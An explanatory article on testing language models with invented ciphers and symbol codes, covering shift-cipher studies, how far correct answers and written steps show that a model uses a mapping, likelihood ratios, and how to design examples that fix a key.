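# Evaluating language models on novel symbol encodings: what a correct, well-explained answer does and does not show

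## Novel symbol encodings and the question they pose

An encoding is a way of writing messages in which symbols stand for other symbols, words or numbers. Morse code is one, and so is writing each letter as its place in the alphabet. Researchers often test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on encodings that are probably new to the models, such as a scrambled alphabet or a set of made-up signs for the digits. The model has to decode a message or answer a question written in the code. It can reach the right answer in several ways, only some of which involve using the code.

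OpenAI published one exchange of this kind when it launched o1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the model, and the Swedish edition of the post, *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), prints the exchange in full. The prompt gave one solved case, in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stands for "Think step by step", and then asked the model to decode "oyekaijzdf aaptcg suaokybhai ouow aqht mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz". GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, split the new string at its spaces and then asked for more information about the rules. The early version of o1, o1-preview, wrote that each encoded word is twice as long as its plain counterpart, cut the string into pairs of letters and, after several false starts, tried averaging the letters' places in the alphabet. In the pair "oy", o is the 15th letter and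 y is the 25th, so the average is 20, which is T. The pair "fj" gives 8, or H. The rule held for all fifteen pairs of the solved case and decoded the new string as "THERE ARE THREE R'S IN STRAWBERRY".

The method is right, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Of the 27 letter pairs in the new message, 19 do not occur in the solved example, so copying from it would not have been enough. But the encoded string has no apostrophe, so o1-preview supplied the one in its answer. In the long working before its tidy final answer, the model also counts 22 letters in the last word, which has 20, and repeatedly tries to explain a leftover z before it recounts. After decoding STRAWBERRY, it writes that the word "makes sense", and after completing the sentence, it writes that the sentence is true. The model had a rule for the code, but it could also use its knowledge of English. How much of the answer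 came from the rule, and how much from knowing English?

A single success also does not show how often a model succeeds. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested the finished o1 on 262 messages in a cipher modeled on the one in OpenAI's demonstration, with three solved examples in each prompt. The model decoded about half of the messages without an error.

### The terms

The plain message is the message before encoding, here "Think step by step". The mapping, or key, specifies what the code's symbols stand for. It can follow a short rule, as in OpenAI's cipher, or be an arbitrary list that one has to know entry by entry.

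A substitution cipher replaces each letter of a message with another letter or sign, using a fixed key. If the key turns C into Q, A into M and T into E, then CAT becomes QME. A cipher can also replace units larger than letters. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) swaps whole words and pieces of words with one another, so that every "school" in a text becomes "apple".

A mapping is bijective, or one-to-one, if no two letters share a symbol and no letter has two symbols. Every encoded message then decodes to exactly one plain message. If the key turned both A and O into M, a reader could not tell whether QME meant CAT or COT. OpenAI's cipher is not bijective either, because both "oy" and "su" average to T. One plain message therefore has many encoded forms, but each still decodes to only one text.

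A shift cipher is a substitution cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. It is usually called rot-k, where k is the number of places. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, give the example of FDW in rot-3, which becomes CAT when each letter is moved back three places. Only 25 shifts change the text, whereas a general substitution cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. The most common shift on the internet is rot-13, which forum users use to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions ("fgnl" is "stay"); rot-1 and rot-3 appear in tutorials. Training on internet text therefore exposes a model to plenty of rot-13, which most people can't read.

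Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. They produce text one token at a time, choosing among likely continuations. Prabhakar and colleagues picked seven-letter test words that each consist of two tokens for GPT-4, one of three letters and one of four. GPT-4 therefore writes such a word as two units, even though the cipher works on its seven individual letters.

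In-context examples are solved cases in the prompt, from which the model may infer the mapping without further training. OpenAI's prompt had one. Written steps, or chain of thought, are the text a model produces between the question and its final answer. Users had to ask older models for these steps, but o1 and later reasoning models produce them because of their training. Users do not always see the raw steps; for the o1 series, OpenAI showed a model-written summary instead.

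### Key given, key inferred, code to crack

Tests with strange codes differ most in how much of the mapping the tester hands over.

The tester can give the model the whole key. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) puts a table in the prompt that assigns a new symbol to each digit, the plus sign and the equals sign, followed by an addition written in those symbols. The model has to translate the sum and work it out. The researchers used five additions, from 854 + 936 up to 49053 + 76812, and ran each one ten times in every version of the test. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, the four models tested (GPT-4o, o1 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek) gave the right total in 94% to 100% of runs. A more misleading version used ordinary words, chosen so that the encoded sum 34825 + 6071 read as a question about the capital of France. With one-word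 questions of this sort, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 40%, although the table was still in the prompt. A test that supplies the key therefore measures whether a model can apply a mapping and keep to it, but cannot show that the model would have found the mapping unaided.

To test for that, the tester withholds the table and supplies in-context examples. Fang and colleagues did this with tasks such as judging whether a product review is favourable. They swapped some of the words in the reviews under a fixed key, showed the model example reviews with the correct judgements, and asked it to judge a new review under the same key. The model never sees a swapped word next to its original, so any evidence about the key is indirect. Li and colleagues provided direct evidence. Each of their prompts shows three plain messages with their encoded forms, then a new encoded message to decode, and an answer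 counts as correct only if every character matches. They encoded the same 262 messages with nine ciphers, giving 2,358 items, so the ciphers can be compared on identical content. The best score in early 2025 was 45%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which belongs to a generation of models long since replaced.

If the prompt contains neither a key nor examples, the model has to recognise the code or crack it. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes such items, which are short texts or rows of symbols encrypted with an unknown cipher. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* describes a similar trial of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on old encrypted postcards. It separates transcribing the picture from deciphering the transcript, so that misread signs can be distinguished from failed decipherment.

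Results on code-breaking have changed quickly, so older findings need dates. In March, *Rashid* (2026) used ciphers to disguise real languages as ones a model had not seen. The model could not undo an unknown substitution cipher when the underlying language was also unknown. Given disguised Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, it kept guessing English. In July, *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five leading models on cryptographic schemes that experts already know how to break in practice, and the models broke between 65% and 86% of them. These tasks are too different for the results to show a trend, but it is no longer safe to assume that a model cannot crack a code just because the prompt lacks the key.

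At the end of September 2026, Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single prompt and a poor scan of a French military letter from 1809. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the text contains 1,300 signs, 155 of them different, with several interchangeable signs for each common letter of the alphabet. Astra produced a reading in six hours. While researching on the web, it found a historian's partial table for 33 of the signs, which account for about a third of the text. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* adds that the model completed the key with its own solver program, which repeatedly alters a trial key and mostly keeps the changes that improve the text. The result therefore reflects a model with web access and the means to run code,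 which is a different test from giving a model only a prompt.

The reading itself looks reliable, because a wrong key is very unlikely to turn 1,300 signs into coherent French, whereas a single encoded word of five different letters could be any plain word of five different letters. Church also published a script that regenerates the text from the signs. Historians could also check the reading against Napoleon's own order, much of which the letter repeats, but part of the order was in print by 1865, so some of the expected answer was available before anyone cracked the code. People using AI have also cracked most of a list of unsolved historical ciphers since mid-September, according to Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains the list and is quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*.

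These settings describe what the tester puts in the prompt, but they do not determine what the model does with it. One of the nine ciphers in *CipherBank* is rot-13, in which "Peter was born" becomes "Crgre jnf obea", and a model that recognises rot-13 does not need the three examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded 55% of those messages but under 1% of the same messages in Atbash, another simple cipher, which reverses the alphabet. The gap suggests familiarity with rot-13, but o1 did better on Atbash, so that explanation does not hold for every model. Astra, by contrast, started with a code to crack, then looked for and found part of the key.

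### Why researchers use strange codes

An ordinary examination question, or one very like it, may have appeared in a model's training text. This is much less likely for a question in a newly invented code. Fang and colleagues consider the unreadability of their scrambled reviews an advantage for this reason, and De Leeuw and colleagues wanted problems that could not be solved from memory alone. A new item can still rely on a familiar method. The FlagEval set has new answers, but its ciphers closely follow those of an existing collection, so a model may have learned the method in training even where it could not have memorized the answer.

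Shift ciphers serve a related purpose by separating difficulty from familiarity. A shift of 12 takes more work than a shift of 2. A shift of 13 takes the most, because larger shifts can be decoded by counting forwards (25 places back is one place on), but it is also the shift that appears most often in models' training data. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and then jumped at 13. The decline is consistent with a procedure that has a small chance of error at each step, and the jump is consistent with recall. They concluded that GPT-4 was using both.

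Other researchers draw less mixed conclusions. De Leeuw and colleagues take the errors of the models they tested as a sign that language models have no genuine capacity to reason, which is hard to reconcile with o1's perfect score on every version of their test except the one with one-word questions. Fang and colleagues found that models did modestly better on consistent codes than on inconsistent ones, and take this as evidence that models do learn from the examples they are given. The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. Whether a model has a particular mapping is a narrower question that is easier to test.

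Codes are also a good way to test whether a model's written steps can be trusted. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that hidden steps might let people "read the mind" of a model, assuming the steps are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. In a letter-by-letter decoding, each step has one right answer and does not depend on its neighbours, so a grader can mark the steps separately from the result. Prabhakar and colleagues describe how a model may decode S, T, A, Z one letter at a time and then give STAY as the word, because STAY is likelier text. If the message really was STAY, the final answer is correct even though the last decoding step is wrong.

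### Ten symbols for ten digits

A small invented test can carry most of these questions. A tester makes up ten symbols and assigns them to the digits 0 to 9 in a random order. Short nonsense syllables will do for symbols, since they are easy to print:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | lom | vab | fep | rux | bax | pid | dof | jat | gup | keb |

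The mapping is bijective, and it is one of 3,628,800 possible assignments. No rule generates it, so a model cannot work out the symbol for 9 from the symbols for 7 and 8. The tester keeps the table private. The prompt shows four encoded numerals beside their plain forms:

- rux lom jat = 307
- bax fep = 42
- pid vab gup = 518
- dof keb = 69

Read from left to right, the examples show each symbol exactly once. The task is then to give the plain form of "gup bax dof", which is 846.

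In this form, the model has to infer the key. If the tester prints the table in the prompt, the model only has to apply the key, and the test is close to that of De Leeuw and colleagues. Without a table or examples, the model would have to decipher the code, and a list of random numerals would barely help, because nearly any assignment of digits turns the list into equally plausible numerals. Correct sums would help, because a sum such as "lom + lom = lom" can only be true if lom is 0.

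Suppose a model gets the version with four examples and replies that gup stands for 8, bax for 4 and dof for 6, so the numeral is 846. Every step and the answer are correct. The reply uses three of the ten symbols, and the prompt showed each one next to a numeral containing its digit.

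## How much a correct answer with good-looking steps proves

The reply "846" supports the claim that the model has the mapping only to the extent that a model without the mapping would be less likely to give it. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(reply, if the model has the mapping) ÷ P(reply, if it does not)

The tester multiplies their prior odds for the claim by the ratio. If they thought the claim was as likely to be true as false, a reply with a ratio of 4 should raise their odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however fluent the reply.

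The denominator of the ratio is the harder part to estimate, because it depends on how a model without the mapping would arrive at its answer. Suppose a model with the mapping answers "gup bax dof" correctly 95% of the time. A model that guesses three-digit numbers at random gives the correct answer, 846, about once in 900 tries, so the ratio against random guessing is 855. If the tester had instead asked about "bax fep", which the prompt already translates as 42, a model that copies from the prompt would be right almost every time, and the ratio against copying would be about 1.

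A tester seldom knows which shortcut a model without the mapping would use. The denominator of the ratio is therefore an average over all possible shortcuts, weighted by how likely each one is, so a single reliable shortcut can keep the ratio low. If there is a 10% chance that such a model uses a shortcut that always works, the ratio cannot exceed 10. Even a hundred correct answers to questions of the same kind would not raise this limit, because the shortcut works on all of them.

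Written steps likewise add evidence only if a model that reached the right answer some other way would have written worse ones. Often its steps would be just as good. For example, a model that has guessed STAY for "fgnl" can line up the two words and write that f stands for s, g for t, n for a and l for y. Asking for the steps before the answer makes this harder but does not rule it out. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, suggest that a model choosing between several lines of reasoning may favour one that ends in a plausible answer.

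### Other routes to the right answer

A model can guess the message from its context, because a prompt about ciphers makes some answers likely before the model has used any of the code. In *Rashid*, the study that disguised real languages, the model often correctly named Polish as the hidden language, although it could not undo the cipher. Some wrong guesses are easy to spot because they break the cipher's one-to-one mapping. For example, no one-to-one key turns QMMQ into STAY, because M would have to stand for both T and A. *ALICE* (2025), which presents a neural network built to solve substitution ciphers, reports that general language models often make this kind of error. Checking the mapping can't reveal a correct guess, because the right message always fits the key.

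A model can also answer correctly because it is familiar with a particular cipher. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and measured how much probability each model put on each of the 26 possible shifts (counting a shift of zero). Random strings give no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would put about 4% on each. All three models preferred particular shifts. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, which the researchers think may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, a shift of three. If a test happens to use the shift a model favours, the model can get the right answer because of that preference. The leading models are far larger than these three, so the strength of their preferences may differ.

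A model that decodes most of a message may be able to guess the rest. Li and colleagues noticed that the models in their *CipherBank* test often replaced a word with a synonym. Applying a key letter by letter cannot produce a synonym, so the models must have decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from context. Exact-match grading marks a synonym wrong, but a model that guesses the original word gets full marks. The researchers then added noise to the 40 messages that were most predictable to a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and that of o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, fell from 24% to 6%. Guessing from context would explain the drop, though noisy text may also be harder to decode for other reasons.

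Testers sometimes leave cues unencoded. The main *CipherBank* test encoded only the letters, so "April 23, 1985" became "Ncevy 23, 1985" in rot-13. A five-letter word before a day and a year is almost certainly March or April, whatever the cipher. When Li and colleagues encoded the digits as well, scores dropped considerably. The models may have been using the numbers as cues, but encoding the digits also gave them more to decode.

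Finally, the model may follow a wrong rule that gives the right answer on the item tested. Moving thirteen places forward or back leads to the same letter, so a model that moves in the wrong direction still decodes rot-13 perfectly. GPT-4 did confuse the directions. On shifts of 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues found that its letter steps clustered around the correct shift and 26 minus the correct shift. They attribute GPT-4's high accuracy on rot-13 to recall, but part of it may be because moving in the wrong direction still gives the right letter.

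### The 2024 shift-cipher study

Prabhakar and colleagues designed their study to vary several of these influences separately. They used GPT-2, a much older model, to estimate how probable each seven-letter word was in the sentence 'The word is "..."'. They then formed five bins, evenly spaced by log probability, and tested GPT-4 on 100 words from each. The top bin contains words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the bottom bin contains strings such as "xcbrouw" and "jsxrouw". They encoded each word with 25 different shifts, which made 12,500 items.

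Every prompt named the shift and included a solved example, so the study tests applying a key, not finding one. The prompts differed in the kind of working they asked for:

- The standard prompt asked for the decoded word, with no steps. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts.
- A second prompt asked for the word one letter at a time. GPT-4 averaged 32%.
- A third supplied each letter's position in the alphabet and the formula for the shift. GPT-4 did better than with plain letter steps, but its accuracy still peaked at rot-13.
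- The last replaced letters with numbers throughout, so that "fgnl" became 5, 6, 13, 11 and the answer was 18, 19, 0, 24 instead of "stay". GPT-4 scored almost perfectly at every shift.

The number task shows that GPT-4 could do the arithmetic. A model that simply applied the rule would have done about as well with letters if it knew their positions. The third prompt gave GPT-4 those positions, but it still did worse with letters, so something about producing letters and words interfered.

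Part of the interference came from how probable the answer was. On rot-13, with letter-by-letter steps, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. The shift, the instructions and the number of letters were the same for both groups. Every word was also two tokens long for GPT-4, so the gap can't be explained simply by nonsense words splitting into more tokens.

Occasional slips could account for the fall in accuracy from rot-1 to rot-12. If each move of one place along the alphabet has a 1% chance of going wrong, a seven-letter word in rot-1 needs seven moves and comes out right 93% of the time. In rot-12 it needs 84 moves and comes out right 43% of the time. Rot-13 needs 91 moves, so accuracy should fall a little further, to 40%, but GPT-4's accuracy rose.

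To test whether these patterns came from just a few words, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes that are either right or wrong. The probability of the plain word, the frequency of the shift in web text, the size of the shift and the number of moves in the shorter direction all had highly significant effects. The probability of the encoded string, which they included as a check, had no significant effect.

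GPT-4's accuracy depended on writing out the decoded letters. Prabhakar and colleagues told it to carry out the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In another version, they first showed it the full working and then asked it to think of each letter without writing it. Both times, accuracy fell to about the level of the prompt with no steps. Without the written letters, GPT-4 often guessed from context, and many of its answers were words that suit a conversation about codes and computers, such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Javascript".

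The steps in the solved example mattered much less. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced the example's decoded letters with random ones, or when they described the cipher as rot-13 but showed an example in rot-14. GPT-4 evidently took the shift from the description or from memory, and used the example mainly as a guide to layout. A tester who saw only the correct answers might have concluded that the model had learned the code from the example.

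### Right answers after wrong steps

The study also recorded how often GPT-4's final answers agreed with its working. It counted the steps as correct only if the letters, when joined, spelled the right word. The table gives the results for 100 words in each row. The last column is a likelihood ratio calculated from those counts, which is the share of correct answers after correct steps divided by the share of correct answers after wrong steps.

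| Words and cipher | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Probable, rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 1.4 |
| Improbable, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 | 26 |
| Improbable, rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 | 1.9 |

For 100 probable words in rot-13, GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers. It answered correctly in 15 of the 16 cases with correct steps and in 55 of the 84 with wrong steps. A correct answer was about 1.4 times as likely after correct steps as after wrong ones ((15/16) ÷ (55/84)). A tester who knew only that 16% of the chains of steps were correct would raise that estimate to 15 in 70, or 21%, after seeing a correct answer. Chains with wrong steps ended in a correct answer 65% of the time. Prabhakar and colleagues put this figure at 55%, but that is a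 share of all 100 words, including those with correct steps.

By contrast, a correct answer is strong evidence of correct steps when the message is an improbable word in rot-4. GPT-4 answered correctly after 7 of 21 correct chains and only 1 of 79 wrong ones. The ratio of these rates, (7/21) ÷ (1/79), is about 26, and a correct answer raises the chance that the steps were right from 21% to 88%. There are few other ways to reach the right answer because the cipher is less familiar and the word is nearly impossible to guess. The drawback of using such messages is that GPT-4 gave a wrong answer after two thirds of its correct chains.

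The figure of 26 depends on a single case in which a right answer followed wrong steps. With three such cases, it would have been about 9. A standard approximate 95% interval for the figure is about 3 to 200, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for probable words in rot-13. The counts are enough to show that the two kinds of item differ, but not to measure by how much.

The table also puts chains with one wrong letter and chains with seven in the same "wrong steps" category. If GPT-4 had decoded every letter of "mariner" correctly except the sixth, it could easily have recovered the word from the rest. Many of the 55 cases may be like this, which would mean the model was applying much of the mapping and using its knowledge of English to correct the result.

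Writing correct steps is different from having the mapping. GPT-4 decoded 26 of the improbable words in rot-13, 19 of them after wrong steps, and knowledge of English cannot supply a string like "jsxrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could produce a rot-13 answer either from the letters in its written steps or directly from the encoded text, using what it learned in training. If so, it had the rot-13 mapping in some form even when its written steps were wrong. Conversely, a model may write perfect rot-13 steps from memory but be unable to do the same with an invented alphabet. The ratios in the table therefore measure how well a correct answer indicates correct steps, and the ratio for having the mapping could be higher or lower.

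In three of these four sets, GPT-4's final answers were more accurate than the words it would have given by joining up the letters from its steps. For probable words in rot-13, 70 answers were correct, compared with 16 from the steps. The exception was improbable words in rot-4, where GPT-4 gave 8 correct answers and its steps would have given 21. Prabhakar and colleagues say that the final answers were generally less accurate than the joined letters, but their statement covers all the shifts, so it may still hold overall.

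Their main conclusion is that GPT-4 used a noisy form of reasoning, influenced by memory and by the probability of the answer. It could decode less familiar shifts, with errors that increased with the number of moves, which recall alone would not explain. But "mariner" was also much easier for it than "xcbrouw", which would not be expected if it were only following rules. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, also tested, showed similar patterns. The case for a mixture of reasoning and these other influences is strong for this task, though the researchers studied only one type of task and ran each evaluation once.

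### Later models on shift ciphers

GPT-4's scores are out of date. The study used a version from June 2023, and reasoning models have since become much better at the same task. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) used seven-letter words from the most probable bin, with 25 words for each of the 25 shifts. With a simple step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o decoded 80% of them. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, decoded between 94% and 98%, depending on how much reasoning effort the researchers allowed. Under a different prompt, o3-mini at its highest effort setting scored only 25%, which they attribute to badly formatted answers.

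o3-mini's score of 98% across all 25 shifts is far stronger evidence than one correct reply. Remembering rot-13 would cover only one item in 25, so o3-mini could clearly handle unfamiliar shifts. But the test contained only probable words. With GPT-4, a tester could learn least about the model's steps from correct answers on such words. The score therefore doesn't show how often o3-mini decoded every letter and how often it recognised a word from most of them.

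Tests with less predictable messages suggest that the older weaknesses remained when models first learned to reason at length. McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview, the model from OpenAI's demonstration, on a different set of messages. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It was about equally accurate on rot-13 and the much rarer rot-12 when the messages were highly probable, but it did better on rot-13 when they were less probable.

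Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave models 25 texts of real English words and 25 of nonsense words, and told them the shift. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded all of the real texts at a shift of three but only 28% of the nonsense texts. At a shift of nine, the figures were 68% and 32%. Real words had a larger advantage at three, the more familiar shift, which fits a mixture of recall and guessing. Musawi and Lu favour memorization as the explanation, but nonsense words may also break into more tokens, which could account for some of the gap.

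Their examples also include the opposite of the failure that is most common for GPT-4 in the table. GPT-4o decoded each letter of the nonsense word "rakibo" correctly but then gave the answer as "ranker". When the researchers asked it to print a full table of letter pairs along with its answer, the table was always correct. At a shift of six, only 10% of its answers for real words were correct, so printing a correct table did not ensure that the model would use it.

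Musawi and Lu also tested reasoning models on nonsense texts. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, decoded none of them. Its working often flagged the output as possibly wrong because it was not English, and it ran out of space before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1's working raised similar doubts about the one text it was given, "rakibo zlmqwe", but the model decoded it correctly. It then failed in all five attempts to encode the same text, usually because it swapped or changed a letter or two at the end of otherwise sound working. One text is too little to judge R1 by, but the doubts show a limit of checking whether the output is readable English. That check supported o1-preview's answer when it found a sentence about strawberries, but it counts against a correct answer when the message is nonsense.

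These models also do better when they are told the cipher. In *CipherBank*, where the model has to infer the cipher from three examples, R1 decoded 73% of the rot-13 messages and o1 decoded 60%. When Li and colleagues named the cipher in the prompt in a further test, R1's accuracy rose by 32 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 5. For R1, at least, much of the difficulty had been in identifying the rule, so decoding a named shift would have been poor evidence that it could infer one.

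The models of 2026 are more capable still. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the full key of an encryption scheme called SpoC, an attack that the researchers believe nobody had reported before. Such models can very probably shift seven letters four places along the alphabet. But that result does not show which method they would use on an easy item, and a stronger model is also better at guessing, recalling and completing.

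High scores can make the difference between routes to an answer harder to see. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview decoded rot-12 and rot-13 with nearly equal accuracy but used far more tokens on rot-12, so the rarer cipher still took more work. GPT-4's ratios do not carry over to a newer model, so a tester who wants to know how much a correct answer from that model proves has to measure how often it succeeds when the mapping is missing.

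## Stating the claim and checking that the examples fix the mapping

Before measuring how often a model succeeds without the mapping, a tester has to decide what "having the mapping" means. The phrase can cover at least five claims, and a model may satisfy only some of them.

| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the code | It names the kind of code when asked, and does better on familiar codes than on equally easy unfamiliar ones |
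| The model can apply a supplied key | With the table in the prompt, it decodes new messages, whichever key the tester draws |
| The model can infer the key from examples | It decodes new messages without the table, provided the examples cover their symbols |
| The model can state the key | Asked what each symbol means, it gives the right list |
| The model reaches its answer through the steps it writes | If a step changes, the answer changes to match |

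A model can appear to infer a code that it remembers from training, such as rot-13. Fang and colleagues distinguish between retrieving a task known from training and learning a new one from the prompt. They doubt that anyone can separate the two perfectly, because a model learning a new code must still retrieve what it knows about language.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, express the difference between applying and inferring as two formulas. Slightly simplified, they are:

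- key supplied: answer = apply(rule, message)
- key inferred: answer = apply(infer(examples), message)

If the model did not use a shortcut, a correct answer without the key in the prompt supports the claims that the model found the key and used it. A wrong answer does not show whether the model failed to find the key or failed to use it. Running the same items again with the key in the prompt helps distinguish these two failures.

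An evaluation can easily test one claim and report another. Ma and colleagues measure a model's accuracy on tasks with ordinary symbols, then swap the symbols at random and measure how far accuracy falls. They treat high accuracy with a small fall as a sign that the model can infer rules. But in their definition of the score, the model receives the rule both times. That result would then show that the model can apply a given rule to unfamiliar symbols, which it might do without being able to infer the rule itself.

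A claim about inference also has to hold for new keys. Ma and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks with swapped symbols. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 60% on a task with the same kind of swap, but did not rise similarly on a task with a different kind of swap. They conclude that the model had mostly memorized particular patterns of swapping. A tester who reuses one key for every item could mistake such memorization for inference.

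Being able to state a key is also different from being able to use it. In Musawi and Lu's work, GPT-4o printed a correct letter table but still decoded most of the words wrongly. A model might also decode well but state the key incorrectly when asked.

The claim about written steps concerns whether they caused the answer. If a model writes that dof stands for 9 but then answers 846, using 6 for dof, the answer did not come from that step.

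Finally, the claim should specify whether the model works alone or with tools, especially code execution. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 5% alone on Ma and colleagues' arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases and 95% inside AutoGen, a framework that lets several copies of a model work together and run programs. On the tasks with swapped symbols, it scored 44% alone and 43% in AutoGen. AutoGen changes more than access to code, so these figures do not isolate the effect of code, but they do show that a claim about what GPT-4o-mini can do is incomplete without specifying the setup.

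For the invented digit code, a complete claim might be: "Without code tools, the model can infer a randomly drawn ten-symbol key from four examples and decode at least 90% of new three-digit numerals." The tester can write this down before collecting replies, and a score of 60% on a large set of items would refute it.

### Counting the keys that remain

A model can infer a key only if the prompt contains enough information to fix it. For a one-to-one table, this can mostly be checked by counting. Ten symbols can stand for ten digits in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If the examples don't cover u of the symbols, u! keys remain.

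| Symbols covered | Keys left | Chance of guessing one uncovered symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | Certain, by elimination |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 5 |
| 0 | 3,628,800 | 1 in 10 |

The digit test has four examples: "rux lom jat = 307", "bax fep = 42", "pid vab gup = 518" and "dof keb = 69". All four are needed, because each contains symbols that appear in no other example. Without "pid vab gup = 518", the examples cover only seven symbols, and six keys remain possible. The test item "gup bax dof" could then be 846, 546 or 146, and the model could not work out which. A tester may leave out an example as an experiment, but an accidental omission forces the model to guess and makes it look worse than it is.

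Elimination works only if the model is told that there are exactly ten symbols and that each stands for a different digit. Otherwise, the last symbol could be a second sign for 7. The tester can state these facts in the prompt or show all ten symbols in the examples. Showing them all is safer if the claim is about reading a key from examples, since a model that can do that might still fail at elimination.

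Even examples that cover every symbol fix the mapping only if we assume how to read them. If the encoded numerals run from right to left, "rux lom jat = 307" means that jat is 3, lom is 0 and rux is 7. The four examples still give each symbol a different digit, so they don't rule this reading out. Under it, "gup bax dof" becomes 925. Most readers would assume that the code runs from left to right, and a model probably would too, but the examples do not establish it. A fifth example, "rux gup = 38", would settle the direction, because reading it from right to left with the digits implied by the other examples gives 57.

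The original four examples do not determine the direction because they show each symbol only once. Repeated symbols let the model check a guess about the key and let the tester rule out other interpretations.

Counting symbols is also not enough when an example gives indirect evidence. The encoded sum "pid + pid = vab lom" contains three symbols. Two equal digits with a two-digit sum must each be at least 5, and the sum must begin with 1. So vab is 1, but pid still has five possible values, each of which determines lom. The other seven symbols can take the remaining digits in 5,040 ways, which leaves 25,200 possible keys.

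A short program can do this check for any set of examples. It goes through all 3,628,800 keys, discards those that contradict an example, and decodes the test item with each of the rest. If every remaining key gives the same answer, the item is fair, even if the examples don't determine every symbol. If the answers differ, the tester has to add an example or drop the item. The program checks only the readings the tester includes, so the tester would have to add the right-to-left reading.

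Examples picked at random are likely to leave out some symbols. On average, ten random digits miss between three and four of the ten symbols, and it takes about 29 to include them all. Fang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing example reviews that contained the swapped words in the review under test. If the review had more swapped words than there were examples, they picked some of the words at random and found an example for each, so the other words might not appear in any example.

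A word can appear in an example without its meaning being clear. Fang and colleagues' prompts never show a swapped word beside its original, so the examples may not give the model enough information to tell what the word stands for.

A similar gap can arise when a tester generates the code automatically. Ma and colleagues collect every character in a task's solved examples, question and answer, then draw a random one-to-one mapping for the whole set. Some characters in the question or answer may still not occur in any example, so the tester has to check for this separately.

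To support a claim that a model has the whole letter key, the test items must also use all 26 letters between them, which takes at least four seven-letter words. One such word uses at most seven entries in the key, and words with repeated letters use fewer. In the 2024 shift-cipher study, "mariner" uses six and "paywall" uses five. If the code is an arbitrary table, 21! keys, or about 5 × 10¹⁹, decode "paywall" correctly but differ on the other letters.

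### When a message fixes its own key

If the prompt has no solved examples, the encoded text is the only evidence about the key. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how long such a text must be before only one key gives a sensible reading, a length called the unicity distance.

The amount of encoded text needed to determine the key depends on the size of the key and the redundancy of the language. The size of the key in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible keys. Redundancy measures how far the language's letters are from random. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters around it make some choices much more likely than others. The difference, about 3.2 bits, is the redundancy per letter.

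Decoding a message with a wrong key usually gives something close to a random string. The chance that a random string of r letters reads as English is roughly 2^(−3.2r). Multiplying this by the number of keys gives the expected number of sensible readings:

expected sensible readings ≈ 2^(key size in bits − 3.2r)

The unicity distance is the length at which this number falls to one, which is the key size divided by the redundancy. A general substitution cipher has 26! keys, or about 88.4 bits, so its unicity distance is 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters. For a 20-letter message, the formula gives about 22 million keys with a sensible reading, although many of them give the same text because they differ only in letters the message does not use. For a 40-letter message, it gives about one trillionth, so a wrong key is very unlikely to produce sensible text by chance.

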